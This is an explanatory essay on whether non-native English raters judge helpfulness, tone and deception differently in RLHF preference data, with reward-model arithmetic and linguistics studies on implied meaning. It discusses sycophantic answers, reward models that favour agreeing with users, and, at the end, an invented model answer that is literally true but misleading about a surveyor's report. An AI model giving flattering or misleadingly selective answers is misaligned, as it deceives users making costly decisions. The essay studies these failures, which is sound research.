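# Do non-native English raters judge helpfulness, tone and deception differently?

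## Who rates AI answers, and how their English is recorded

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI language model on people's opinions of its answers. A developer shows people two or more answers to the same request, asks which is better, and uses the choices to adjust the model. The method is most useful for judging qualities that software cannot easily test, such as whether advice is tactful, evasive or misleading.

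The people who make these choices are called raters here, though many papers call them annotators or labellers, and the record of their choices is called preference data. Many raters of English text learned English as a second language, and the qualities they judge can depend on a single word. For example, "Your sales forecast is ambitious" may be praise or a warning, and a rater who misses an intended warning scores the answer based on the wrong meaning.

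### From a judgement to a model

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released openly. Each rater saw a request, any earlier conversation, and answers from two different models, then chose a score from -3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters had to prefer one answer or mark both as invalid. They then wrote a justification of 10 to 50 English words. They could search the web but could not use AI tools.

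Three to five people judged each pair independently. NVIDIA's team then threw out any pair that even one rater had marked invalid. For each remaining pair, the team kept the three closest scores, dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them.

This cleaning could hide differences in how raters understand language. Suppose five people judge an answer that contains a veiled criticism, and only one notices it. The filter will probably remove that person's score. If four notice it and one does not, the filter removes the score of the one who missed it, and agreement looks high in both cases. Wang and colleagues report an agreement statistic of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and credit it partly to the filtering.

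OpenAI used a different procedure for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked four to nine answers to the same request. Each ranking produced between 6 pairwise comparisons (for four answers) and 36 (for nine).

Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with its final layer replaced so that it produces a single number instead of words. Training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to receive higher numbers, usually through a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. In the last stage, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.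 For InstructGPT, the main model wrote 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different requests during this stage.

In that last stage, the reward model supplies the scores instead of the raters. It applies patterns from their earlier choices to text that none of them has read, and those patterns can include a misreading that many raters share.

### An example, and the terms it needs

In an invented case, a user plans to leave a salaried job and put $60,000 of savings into a houseplant subscription service. The plan assumes 2,000 subscribers within three months and has no advertising budget. The user asks for an opinion, and a rater has to choose between two answers.

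The flattering answer reads: "What a brilliant idea! Your passion comes through on every page, and 2,000 subscribers is clearly within reach. Trust your instincts and go for it."

The candid answer reads: "You have researched your suppliers carefully. The subscriber figure is perhaps a little optimistic for a business with no advertising. It might be worth finding fifty paying customers before you hand in your notice."

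The flattering answer is sycophantic, meaning it puts pleasing the user ahead of accuracy or candour. Its word "clearly" is a booster, which strengthens a claim. The candid answer uses the hedges "perhaps", "a little" and "might", which weaken claims. Its main advice, not to resign yet, is an implicature, meaning the writer conveys it without stating it. Most fluent readers will infer this advice from the last sentence, but someone who reads the wording literally may find only a small quibble and an optional suggestion.

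A native speaker of English learned it from early childhood, at home or in the community. This includes people who grew up speaking English in Lagos or Delhi as well as in Dublin. A non-native speaker learned it later, for example at school in Warsaw.

Proficiency is a separate measure of how well a person understands and uses the language, based on a test or self-report. The usual scale in Europe is the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which has six levels: A1 and A2 for basic users, B1 and B2 for independent users, and C1 and C2 for proficient users. In the Council of Europe's *Global Scale*, a C1 user can "recognise implicit meaning" in demanding texts, while the B2 summary mentions only understanding the main ideas of a complex text. The C2 summary mentions finer shades of meaning when describing how people express themselves.

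By that description, a B2 rater should follow both answers about the houseplant business but will not necessarily notice the hint against resigning. The descriptions are meant for teachers and examiners and do not measure how often B2 readers miss such a hint.

### Where the raters are

The best-known figures are old and cover few people. InstructGPT's raters came through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data contractor Scale AI, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) puts the team at 40 people. Nineteen of them answered OpenAI's voluntary survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, or about four, four and three people. Seven other countries had roughly one each. The raters in an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), came from many countries but were "more likely to be White and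 American".

None of this shows a rater's first language, since some Filipinos grow up speaking English and some Americans do not. OpenAI also did not use a separate English test to choose its InstructGPT raters. It used four criteria: agreement with the researchers on which text was sensitive, agreement with them on rankings, the quality of answers the candidates wrote to sensitive requests, and a self-assessment of which groups' sensitive topics they could recognise. The ranking and writing exercises would have screened out weak English indirectly. They may also have screened out people who miss understatement, depending on the test items.

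NVIDIA's figures are newer and much larger: over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. The mix depends heavily on the task.

| Raters' location (% of raters) | General requests | Science and mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.3 | 58.9 | 25.3 |
| United Kingdom | 16.9 | 17.0 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 |
| Egypt | under 0.05 | none | 15.4 |
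| Philippines | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Extra entry requirement | none listed | relevant degree | software engineering experience |

About 89% of raters for general requests, where tone matters most, were in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland, compared with about 36% for programming requests. The common picture of English preference data as the work of people in poorer countries therefore fits the programming ratings much better than the general ones. Wang and colleagues list language fluency as an entry requirement only for raters who judged answers in languages other than English.

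The leading laboratories publish far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 disclosures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each made at most three of the 34 disclosures about data, labour, computing and other resources for building a model. One of the 34 covers the pay, location and legal protections of the workers who produce data. It does not cover their command of the language, so a developer could earn the point without reporting it.

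AI companies disclose little about the people who rate their models' answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic states that workers on data platforms help to improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It does not disclose where they are, what they earn or what instructions they follow. In a passage from the later Claude Opus 4.8 system card, reproduced by ConductAtlas, the company commits to safe working practices "regardless of location" but names no country or language requirement. Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to reveal which annotation services they used, according to the research organisation SOMO.

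Fairwork (2025), a project that assesses working conditions, reports that the annotation company Sama has sites in Kenya and Uganda. The American union CWA describes data workers in the United States at the end of long subcontracting chains, including a person who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus. These reports show that the work happens in both rich and poor countries, but they cannot show how much of any model's preference data came from each.

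It is also unclear how much of the judging people still do. Wang and colleagues compare nine public preference datasets, including their own. Five used human raters, two combined human and AI judgments, and two, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. The split is not public for commercial models. Anthropic, for example, treats the sources and purposes of its AI-generated data as proprietary. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation. Replacing human raters with an AI judge would not necessarily remove raters' influence, since developers may have trained the judge on human preferences.

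### What research papers record

Academic researchers disclose more than companies do, but they too report language poorly. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers from the main conferences and one journal in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. They searched titles and abstracts from 2018 to 2025 for terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and ended with 1,603 papers containing 2,667 annotation tasks. They then used an AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract what each paper reported about each task.

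Papers gave the source of their raters for 90.4% of tasks and the raters' expertise for 86.5%. They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% (about 640 tasks) and training for 18.7%. Papers on subjective matters such as humour and hate speech mentioned proficiency slightly more often.

Even the 24% figure overstates what is known about raters' English. The survey covers annotation in all languages and sorts raters only as native, non-native or mixed. It counts a paper as reporting proficiency whether the paper calls its raters "fluent" or gives a B2 or C1 level, and it records both as non-native. If a paper reports an ethnicity that matches the language of the task, the survey counts the raters as native. So some of the 640 tasks may involve no test or questionnaire.

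The AI model also made some errors in extraction. On language proficiency, it matched the researchers' own agreed answers in 84.4% of the cases they checked. The search terms also favoured papers that featured annotation prominently, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their figures may overstate reporting rates in the field as a whole. Only a few datasets, including PRISM, ask each rater about their English.

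### What travels with proficiency

Using country as a stand-in for missing data on English proficiency brings in several other differences, any of which could explain a gap between two groups of raters.

A rater's variety of English, culture and education can all affect their judgments. "Quite good" is often lukewarm in Britain and warmer in the United States, so two native speakers can disagree about it without either making a mistake. A rater may understand the candid answer about the houseplant business perfectly and still, for cultural reasons, think it rude to question a stranger's plans. People who share a variety of English and a culture can also differ in education. Almost 90% of the InstructGPT raters who answered the survey had at least an undergraduate degree, so they were hardly typical of their countries.

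Pay and time pressure vary with place too. Wang and colleagues report that Scale AI considers regional living costs when it sets rates. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers. Raters paid by the task earn more by reading faster, and a hurried native speaker can miss a hint that a careful non-native speaker catches.

The contractor supplying the raters may affect their ratings. In NVIDIA's data, raters working through Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those working through Translated, who judged answers in languages other than English, more often called it slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained raters differently, or that Translated's raters may have had easier requests to judge, so the difference may not reflect language or national temperament.

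A fair test of whether English proficiency affects ratings would compare people with different English scores who share the same country, contractor, pay rate and instructions.

### Four ways two groups can differ

A finding that native and non-native raters "disagree" can mean several things, each with different consequences for a model. The houseplant answers help distinguish these meanings.

- Average score. One group marks everything lower, giving the flattering answer 4 out of 7 and the candid one 5, where the other group gives 5 and 6. This general strictness is called severity. It makes no difference when the same person compares both answers, but it distorts the result if a strict rater marks one answer and a lenient rater marks the other.
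- Consistency. Members of one group vary more, from person to person or from one day to the next. If such errors are independent they are noise, and extra raters reduce them. Where each rater picks the wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of five is wrong about 16% of the time.
- The weight given to each quality. Both groups see that the candid answer advises against resigning, but one cares more about encouragement. This is a difference in values, and better English would not remove it. Instructions can shift the weights as well: OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.
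- Errors on particular items. Some raters take "perhaps a little optimistic" as mild approval and conclude that both answers endorse the plan. They then choose the friendlier one. If most of a group reads the phrase this way, the result is a shared bias, and hiring more people from the same group will not correct it.

Suppose 80% of one group and 60% of another prefer the candid answer. Those percentages cannot show whether the second group is less consistent, likes encouragement more, or missed what the candid answer was hinting at. Asking the same raters to judge the pair again a week later would test their consistency. Asking them what the candid answer advises the user to do about the job would test whether they understood it. Their preference is good evidence of what they value only if they did.

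## Why proficiency could change a rating, and what that would do to a trained model

Research on reading and decision-making in a foreign language suggests at least four ways weaker English could change a rating, besides causing the rater to miss a hint. Some of them would make a non-native rater harder to flatter than a native one. Each would produce a different pattern of results, so experiments can in principle tell them apart.

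### Five possible mechanisms

The simplest explanation is that the rater misses a cue, for example by taking "perhaps a little optimistic" for mild approval. That rater will also fail a comprehension question about the advice. The gap between native and non-native raters should therefore narrow when the writer states the advice outright ("Do not resign yet"), and as raters' English test scores rise, whatever country they come from. Researchers can mistake poor comprehension for a different effect, such as weaker emotion in a foreign language. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* reports that proficiency and comprehension mattered for Russian speakers' moral judgements, although research in this field usually explains such results by weaker emotion.

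A rater may instead understand every word but judge the answer by the conventions of their first language. If speakers of that language normally criticise plans bluntly, for example, three hedges in a row may look evasive. This rater would pass the comprehension question, and would probably make the same choice if both answers were translated into their first language. Raters with equal English scores but different first languages would err in different directions.

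Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that norms of emotional expression vary between populations, but that people within each population also differ widely. Geipel, who studies decisions made in a foreign language, suggests a rival idea, that social norms may come to mind less readily in that language. If so, a rater would apply the home convention less strictly in English, and translating the answers into the rater's first language would change the choice.

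Reading in a second language also takes extra effort, which may leave less attention for judging what the text means. The rater may then rely on features that are easy to spot, such as length, smooth phrasing or a confident tone. Such a rater might prefer "clearly within reach" to "perhaps a little optimistic" because it sounds more certain. A researcher could test this by padding one answer with fluent but irrelevant text. If this explanation is right, non-native raters should prefer the padded answer more often than native raters do, and the difference should grow under a tight time limit.

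There is good evidence that using a second language makes it harder to do another mental task at the same time. *Effects of collaboration on the foreign language side effect* (Hirami, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Chinese students at a Japanese university on how many two-digit sums they could solve in two minutes, with and without playing a word-chain game aloud. Students who played alone solved about 35 sums without the game, 15 while playing in Chinese and 9 while playing in Japanese, average losses of 55% and 72%. All of them had passed the top Japanese examination, roughly level C1. However, only 20 students played alone, and saying words aloud differs from reading. The students also didn't judge any text, so the experiment cannot show that busy readers fall back on length or confidence.

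Words may also carry less emotional force in a foreign language. A rater would recognize "What a brilliant idea!" as praise but feel less of its warmth, so a flattering answer would appeal less. Rudeness would also sting less, and scores for warm and cold answers would move closer together. The rater would still understand both answers, but would react more strongly to them if they were translated into the rater's native language.

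Much of the evidence for this comes from moral dilemmas. People are more willing to kill one person to save five when they read the question in a foreign language. They may be thinking harder about the number of lives, or feeling less horror at killing. *Thinking More or Feeling Less?* describes six experiments that estimated the two tendencies separately. Using a foreign language weakened people's attachment to the rule against killing and did not strengthen their concern for the total number saved, which points to weaker feeling. However, *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) reports two studies that found no difference in the decisions themselves.

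Finally, slow reading could make a rater more careful. Non-native raters would then notice empty praise that native raters miss, and a time limit would remove this advantage. This prediction is nearly the opposite of the one about decoding effort, and one group of psychologists has tested the two predictions against each other.

### The false-memory experiments

The University of Chicago study *Foreign Language Reduces False Memories by Increasing Memory Monitoring* (Grant, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether native Mandarin speakers form more or fewer false memories in English. They should form more if decoding English uses up attention, and fewer if a foreign language makes people check their memories more closely. Each of the two experiments had 120 participants, who on average rated their own English at a little over 5 out of 7.

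In the first experiment, participants heard lists of 15 related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that left out an obvious related word, "sleep". They wrote the words they remembered in one column and, in another, any words that came to mind but had not been on the list. The missing word came to mind for 39% of the English lists and 30% of the Mandarin ones, probably because the researchers had translated lists designed for English. When it did, participants correctly rejected it 58% of the time in English and 45% in Mandarin.

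That supports closer checking, but the two differences cancelled out, so participants falsely remembered the absent word about as often for the English lists (16%) as for the Mandarin ones (17%). They also recalled fewer of the real words in English (48%) than in Mandarin (58%).

The second experiment was more like reading a misleading answer. Participants watched two silent films of crimes and then heard a narrator describe them, one in Mandarin and the other in English. Each description contained nine false details. Participants then answered questions, in the same language as the description, about whether they had seen particular things in the film.

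| Detail in the question | Accepted after a Mandarin description | Accepted after an English description |
|---|---|---|
| False, and the narrator had stated it | 60% | 52% |
| False, and the narrator had been vague about it | 43% | 56% |
| True, and the narrator had stated it | 75% | 67% |
| True, and the narrator had not mentioned it | 62% | 63% |

In Mandarin, hearing a false detail raised acceptance from 43% to 60%. In English it did not raise acceptance, and Grant and colleagues conclude that closer checking removed the effect. However, the vague items account for more of the change than the false statements do. Errors on the vague items were 13 points higher in English, while errors on the false statements were 8 points lower. Acceptance of the narrator's true statements was also 8 points lower in English, so the gap between true and false statements was 15 points in both languages.

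Participants seem to have given the narrator's words less weight in English, whether those words were true or false. A rater who read this way would be harder to charm, but also harder to convince with a sound warning. Grant and colleagues interpret the results for the true items similarly. They also accept that a story in one's native language may overwrite a visual memory more strongly, which would not require participants to have been more careful in English.

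Other experiments on misleading accounts have given different results. In *False Memories in Native and Foreign Languages*, Dolgoarshinnaia and Martin-Luengo (2021) had 56 Russian speakers with at least intermediate English read false accounts of a car robbery. The accounts misled them equally in Russian and English. Grant and colleagues cite one earlier study that found fewer false memories in people's stronger language and another that found no difference.

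Results from word lists are more consistent but have another explanation. *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory* (Suarez and Beato, 2021) reviewed the research and concluded that people form more false memories in their dominant language. This may be because words are more weakly linked to each other in a second language, so a related word that was not on the list comes to mind less often. *Reduced false memory effects for predictable words in L2 speakers of German* supports that explanation, because it found that learners of German were also worse at recognising words they had seen.

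Reasoning experiments give little support to the idea that non-native readers are more careful. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* (Białek, 2023) describes three experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Białek expected them to do better in a foreign language, but they did worse and were less alert to cases where a believable conclusion did not follow. In the first study by Hu and colleagues, English speakers answering in Spanish took longer, felt less sure and changed their minds more often, yet reached the same moral decisions overall. Longer rating times among non-native raters would therefore be weak evidence that they judge each pair more carefully.

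### From raters' choices to a reward

All five mechanisms would affect a trained model by the same route. They change which answers raters choose, and developers fit a reward model to those choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The chance of choosing A depends only on the difference a − b. It is 50% if the difference is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 27% if it is −1. This difference is called the log-odds of choosing A, because it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B.

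The formula has no term for who made the choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the formula's assumptions that annotators do not differ, and adds that real data often violate these assumptions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives one justification for the formula, which assumes that each rater brings a personal bias to the comparison and that these biases follow a bell-like curve centred on zero. That assumption does not hold when many raters share a misreading, because it shifts their biases in the same direction.

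As an invented example, suppose that in the houseplant pair, warmth adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the flattering answer, and noticing the flattery subtracts 1.5. Raters who notice the flattery have log-odds of −1.0 and choose that answer 27% of the time. Raters who miss it respond only to the warmth, so their log-odds are 0.5 and they choose the flattering answer 62% of the time.

If 20% of one group and 40% of another miss the cue, the first group chooses the flattering answer 34% of the time (20% of 62 plus 80% of 27) and the second 41%. Doubling the share who miss the cue adds only seven points, and both groups still prefer the candid answer. A majority chooses the flattering answer only once about 65% of raters miss the cue. If raters who miss it guess instead, the flattering answer never wins a majority, because even a group in which everyone missed the cue would split evenly.

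| Raters who miss the cue | Choose flattering answer, if warmth sways those who miss the cue | Resulting reward difference | Choose flattering answer, if they guess | Resulting reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | −1.00 | 27% | −1.00 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 | 32% | −0.78 |
| 40% | 41% | −0.36 | 36% | −0.57 |
| 65% | 50% | about 0 | 42% | −0.33 |
| 100% | 62% | +0.50 | 50% | 0.00 |

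The same answer wins in the 20% and 40% rows, but the reward model's penalty for flattery falls by almost half, from 0.66 to 0.36. A developer who checked only which answer won would miss this change.

The mechanisms can also mask one another. Suppose 40% of a group miss the cue, but English praise has no emotional effect on anyone in the group, so warmth doesn't make them more likely to choose the flattering answer. Those who miss the cue then split evenly between the two answers, and those who notice it choose the flattering one 18% of the time. The group as a whole chooses it 31% of the time, which is less often than the group in which only 20% missed the cue. So even if one group's preferences look as good as another's, or better, that doesn't show that it understood the answers equally well.

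The last stage of training can enlarge a small difference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this stage, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × reward difference). A higher β means that training puts more weight on reward relative to staying close to the original model. With an invented β of 5, a model that at first writes the two houseplant answers equally often will, after training, write the flattering one 0.7% of the time if no rater misses the cue, 3.5% if 20% do and 14% if 40% do. Training has turned a gap of seven percentage points between the two groups of raters into a fourfold difference in how often the model writes the flattering answer.

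In this example, flattery still becomes rarer than it was before training. Shapira and colleagues show that, when training pressure is weak and the formula fits raters' choices, sycophancy increases if the average log-odds favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. They also tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For about 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to answers that agreed with the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The experiment did not examine raters' language backgrounds, and native speakers who find agreement pleasant could produce the same bias.

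### Why more raters cure noise but not shared bias

Adding raters averages out noise, which helps as long as most raters prefer the candid answer. Suppose 40% of raters miss the cue and choose the flattering answer because it is warmer. A majority of five randomly chosen raters then picks the flattering answer about 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it about 2% of the time.

If 70% of raters miss the cue, adding raters makes the group more likely to pick the flattering answer. A group of five picks it 53% of the time, a group of 101 picks it 63% of the time, and a group of 1,001 picks it 85% of the time. A larger sample shows more reliably what raters tend to choose, including any error that most of them share.

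Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for the effect of raters working under stress, which also applies to a misread hedge. If a share f of the ratings is affected, and the effect changes the chance of choosing an answer by δ, the average changes by f × δ. In the houseplant case, f is 40% and δ is 35 percentage points (62 minus 27), so the share of the group's ratings that favor the flattering answer rises by 14 points, from 27% to 41%. The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so adding more without changing f would not reduce the shift. Recruiting people who are less likely to miss the cue would help because it lowers f.

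Guessing shrinks the reward difference between two answers. At 40% guessing, the difference settles at −0.57 instead of −1.00. Adding more raters will reliably identify the winning answer but will not restore the size of the difference. If raters guess only when the wording is subtle, the reward model will give tact and candour too little weight compared with qualities that everyone can see, such as length.

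A large team of raters may also provide less independent evidence than its size suggests, because raters who work for one contractor share instructions and training, and often a first language. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

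Some methods allow for differences between raters. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes CrowdBT, a version of Bradley–Terry that estimates how often each rater agrees with the true preference. But CrowdBT has to infer that preference from the ratings, so if most raters misread a text in the same way, the few who understood it could look unreliable.

A developer may not be able to tell from the choices alone what went wrong. A group would also choose the flattering answer 41% of the time if everyone noticed the flattery but minded it less, subtracting 0.86 instead of 1.5. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers, so choices between two are not enough. The InstructGPT raters ranked several answers at a time, but a developer who splits such rankings into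 separate pairs loses the record of which choices came from the same person.

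## Experiments on implied meaning and sarcasm

Linguists who study second-language learners ask people directly what a remark means, so they can tell who missed a hint. Their experiments give a rough idea of how often non-native speakers miss implied meanings and which kinds they miss, but cannot show which answer a person would prefer.

### Grice's account and the usual test

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in 1975 how people understand more than a speaker says. In an example from Allott's *Conversational implicature* (2018), Benjamin asks Amelia whether she is having some of the chocolate cake, and she replies, "I'm on a diet." She does not mention cake, but she conveys that she will not have any.

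Grice's explanation is that people expect each other to cooperate in conversation. Indiana University's *Implicature* lists four maxims that make up this expectation:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be brief and orderly.

Amelia's reply looks irrelevant at first. Benjamin assumes it is relevant, remembers people on diets usually avoid cake, and concludes that she is refusing. Reaching that conclusion takes some knowledge of diets as well as English.

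Understanding implied meaning also takes shared expectations about conversation. *Factors Influencing the Comprehension of Conversational Implicatures by Native and Non-Native Speakers* (Kavetska, 2021) recounts an earlier finding from Madagascar. If someone there says their mother is either at home or at the market, listeners do not conclude that the speaker is unsure, because people there often give less information than they have.

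In the usual test, test-takers get a short dialogue with an indirect reply and say what the speaker meant. In one item from *Exploring demographic influences on L2 learners' comprehension of conversational implicatures* (2025), Roger is thinking of using a repair shop. Melanie says she doesn't usually take her car there and that the shop has a bad reputation. The correct answer is that she is advising Roger against it. The wrong answers include a literal one, that a place's reputation is important.

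### Bouton's test

The linguist Lawrence Bouton created the best-known multiple-choice test of implied meaning in 1988. He first asked Americans and non-native speakers to explain dialogues in their own words. He then used the Americans' most common explanation as the correct option and common explanations from the non-native speakers as the wrong ones. A score on this test therefore measures agreement with American readers.

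According to Kavetska, 436 international students took the 33-item test as they entered an American university. They came from six language and cultural groups and had roughly B2-level English. They chose the expected meaning 63% of the time, compared with 86% for 28 Americans. O'Connell (2019), in *Comprehension of Conversational Implicature*, notes that at least 93% of the Americans agreed on 17 of the items, but no more than half agreed on three.

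The students found indirect criticism especially hard. In these items, someone asks for an opinion, and the speaker praises an unimportant feature instead of answering. The students understood 53% of them and the Americans just over 75%. The candid answer about the houseplant business is similar, since it praises the research on suppliers and only hints at the main problem.

Bouton later compared learners who had lived in the United States for 17 months, 33 months, and four to seven years. According to Indiana University, the 17-month group averaged 18.06 and the 33-month group averaged 18.80, which is not a significant difference. Learners seem to have made most of their progress in the first 17 months and improved slowly afterwards. However, the groups contained different people, so the scores cannot show how any one person developed. Bouton (1994), in *Conversational implicature in a second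 language*, also concluded that people learn implied meanings slowly without teaching.

Fixed formulas such as "Is the Pope Catholic?", which means "obviously yes", were among the things that learners did not easily pick up from living in the country. O'Connell reports Bouton's conclusion that such formulas are easy to teach but hard to acquire through exposure, while remarks that depend on context are hard to teach but easier to acquire.

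### A later test with more advanced readers

Bouton's students all had similar English scores, so the 1988 study could not show whether better English would have helped. Kavetska ran a shorter online test of 17 items with 139 non-native and 22 native speakers. Non-native speakers who rated their own English at B2 scored 73%, those at C1 scored 78%, and those at C2 scored 80%. Native speakers scored 85%.

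Kavetska calls the gap negligible from C1 upwards. The gap plausibly narrows as proficiency rises, but the evidence for a threshold at C1 is weak because participants assessed their own English level, came from Kavetska's social network, and in many cases had lived in an English-speaking country.

The two groups scored similarly on indirect criticism. Non-native speakers scored about 59% and native speakers 60% or 65%, depending on which of Kavetska's figures one uses. The gap was smaller than in 1988 mainly because the native speakers did worse. Non-native speakers who had lived in an English-speaking country scored 68% on these items, compared with 49% for those who had not.

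People can read the same remark differently. In one item, a teacher asks a colleague what they thought of a student's term paper, and the colleague replies that it was "well typed". The expected meaning is that the colleague did not like the paper.

| How the colleague felt about the paper (% choosing each answer) | Native English | German | Slavic languages | Romance languages | South Asian languages |
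|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not like it (expected) | 46 | 38 | 33 | 31 | 15 |
| Thought it was good, and liked the form but not the content | 29 | 28 | 43 | 42 | 25 |
| Thought it was certainly well typed | 17 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Liked it and thought it was good | 17 | 14 | 20 | 15 | 25 |

Fewer than half of the native speakers chose the expected answer. Speakers of Slavic and Romance languages most often chose a milder reading, in which the colleague still thinks the paper is good. Their errors look more like a shared bias than noise because they favored the same reading.

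Knowledge of the setting also mattered. Participants who had studied philosophy gave the expected answer to one of the academic items 65% of the time, compared with 31% for everyone else. They had no such advantage on the rest of the test.

### Where proficiency does not explain the difference

Weak English does not easily explain two of Kavetska's results. The 19 speakers of South Asian languages scored 59% overall, the lowest of any group, although Kavetska regards English as a second native language for them. The German speakers scored 86%, slightly above the native English speakers, while 26 other Germans who took the test in German scored 78%. If English had been the obstacle, the German version should have been easier. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways, so these results are only weak evidence that culture or education affected the scores.

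The 2025 study that included Roger's car tested 122 first-year students in Northern Cyprus, all of whom had passed the same B2 examination. Students from Nigeria and Iran scored higher than those of other nationalities, and law students scored higher than students of other subjects. The study compared nationality and subject separately, so one difference could partly explain the other. Some of the Nigerians may also have grown up speaking English. Students with the same B2 certificate still differed in how well they understood hints.

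Other researchers have found a stronger role for proficiency. In *Comprehending implied meaning in English as a foreign language* (2005), the linguist Naoko Taguchi played 38 spoken items to 160 Japanese students and 46 native speakers at an American university. Students with better English understood more implied meanings but did not answer faster, and accuracy and speed were not significantly related. If the same is true of raters, a developer could not use response times to identify those who had understood a subtle answer.

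Taguchi also varied how conventional the replies were. As O'Connell describes the items, one professor puts off a student with a standard polite refusal, "do you mind if we talk about it tomorrow?" In a less conventional item, someone asks Susan whether she likes the people upstairs, and she replies that they are always visiting each other. Students found the conventional replies easier. Hints in AI answers could be of either kind. "You may want to speak to a lawyer" is a familiar form of warning, while readers have to work out from the situation what the houseplant answer implies by suggesting that the user find fifty customers first.

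The study closest in format to AI rating is Carsten Roever's from 2013, which O'Connell also describes. Its ten written items were part of a communication test for people applying to study health sciences in Australia. The 223 native speakers got almost everything right. The 212 non-native speakers, whose English was good enough for university, scored above 80% on seven items and above 70% on two more. They scored 44% on the last item, but the native speakers scored only 57%, so the item may have been faulty. Raters paid by the task may have less reason to read carefully than people applying for a degree course.

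O'Connell's own experiment tested whether understanding hints is a separate skill. In it, 255 learners listened to 60 short recorded conversations, half of which required them to work out an implied meaning. These were slightly harder than the others, though not significantly, and learners who did well on one kind generally did well on the other. Scores on the ordinary questions improved predictions for 15 of the 30 implied-meaning questions, while scores on other implied-meaning questions improved predictions for only six. A general English test would therefore give a fairly good indication of how well someone understands everyday hints, although the Cyprus results suggest that it would miss differences between people at the same level.

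### "Some but not all"

Researchers have also studied a much narrower kind of implied meaning. "Some of the guests left" is literally true if at least one guest left, even if they all did. Most people take it to mean that some stayed, because a speaker who knew that everyone had left would have said so. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, since "some" is a weaker word on the same scale as "all".

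*Assessing scalar implicatures in second language learners* (Mazzaggio, 2026) reviewed 19 experiments with more than 2,500 participants and found that learners generally infer these implied meanings. Results varied with the task, the words tested and whether people learned the language in a classroom or by living among its speakers. Mazzaggio attributes many of the remaining differences to the effort of processing a second language and to habits carried over from the first, rather than to difficulty with implied meaning itself.

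Some learners may draw the inference more often than native speakers. Dupuy, Stateva and colleagues (2017) describe a 2010 experiment with that result but note that other researchers have questioned whether it would replicate. Schulz and Wonnacott (2024), in *Pragmatic competence and pragmatic tolerance in foreign language acquisition*, asked German learners and native English speakers to judge sentences such as "Some elephants have trunks". The two groups did not differ in either their yes-or-no answers or their ratings on a graded scale.

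The match with native speakers can weaken under pressure. When Mazzaggio, Panizza and Surian (2021) used spoken sentences and a time limit, people drew scalar inferences less often in a foreign language. The match can also vary from word to word. In *Scalar diversity and second-language processing of scalar inferences*, Mazzaggio, Longo and colleagues (2025) found that Slovenians reading English drew these inferences about as often as Slovenians reading Slovenian, and that their rates were less similar to those of native English speakers. All the groups took about the same time to draw the inferences. These results suggest that the readers brought a habit from their first language.

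### A misleading answer that is literally true

In an invented case, a user who is buying a flat pastes in the surveyor's report. The surveyor found damp in all five rooms and noted that the boiler passed a safety inspection in 2022 but failed one in 2025. The user asks whether there is anything to worry about, and the model answers: "The surveyor found damp in some of the rooms. The boiler passed its safety inspection in 2022."

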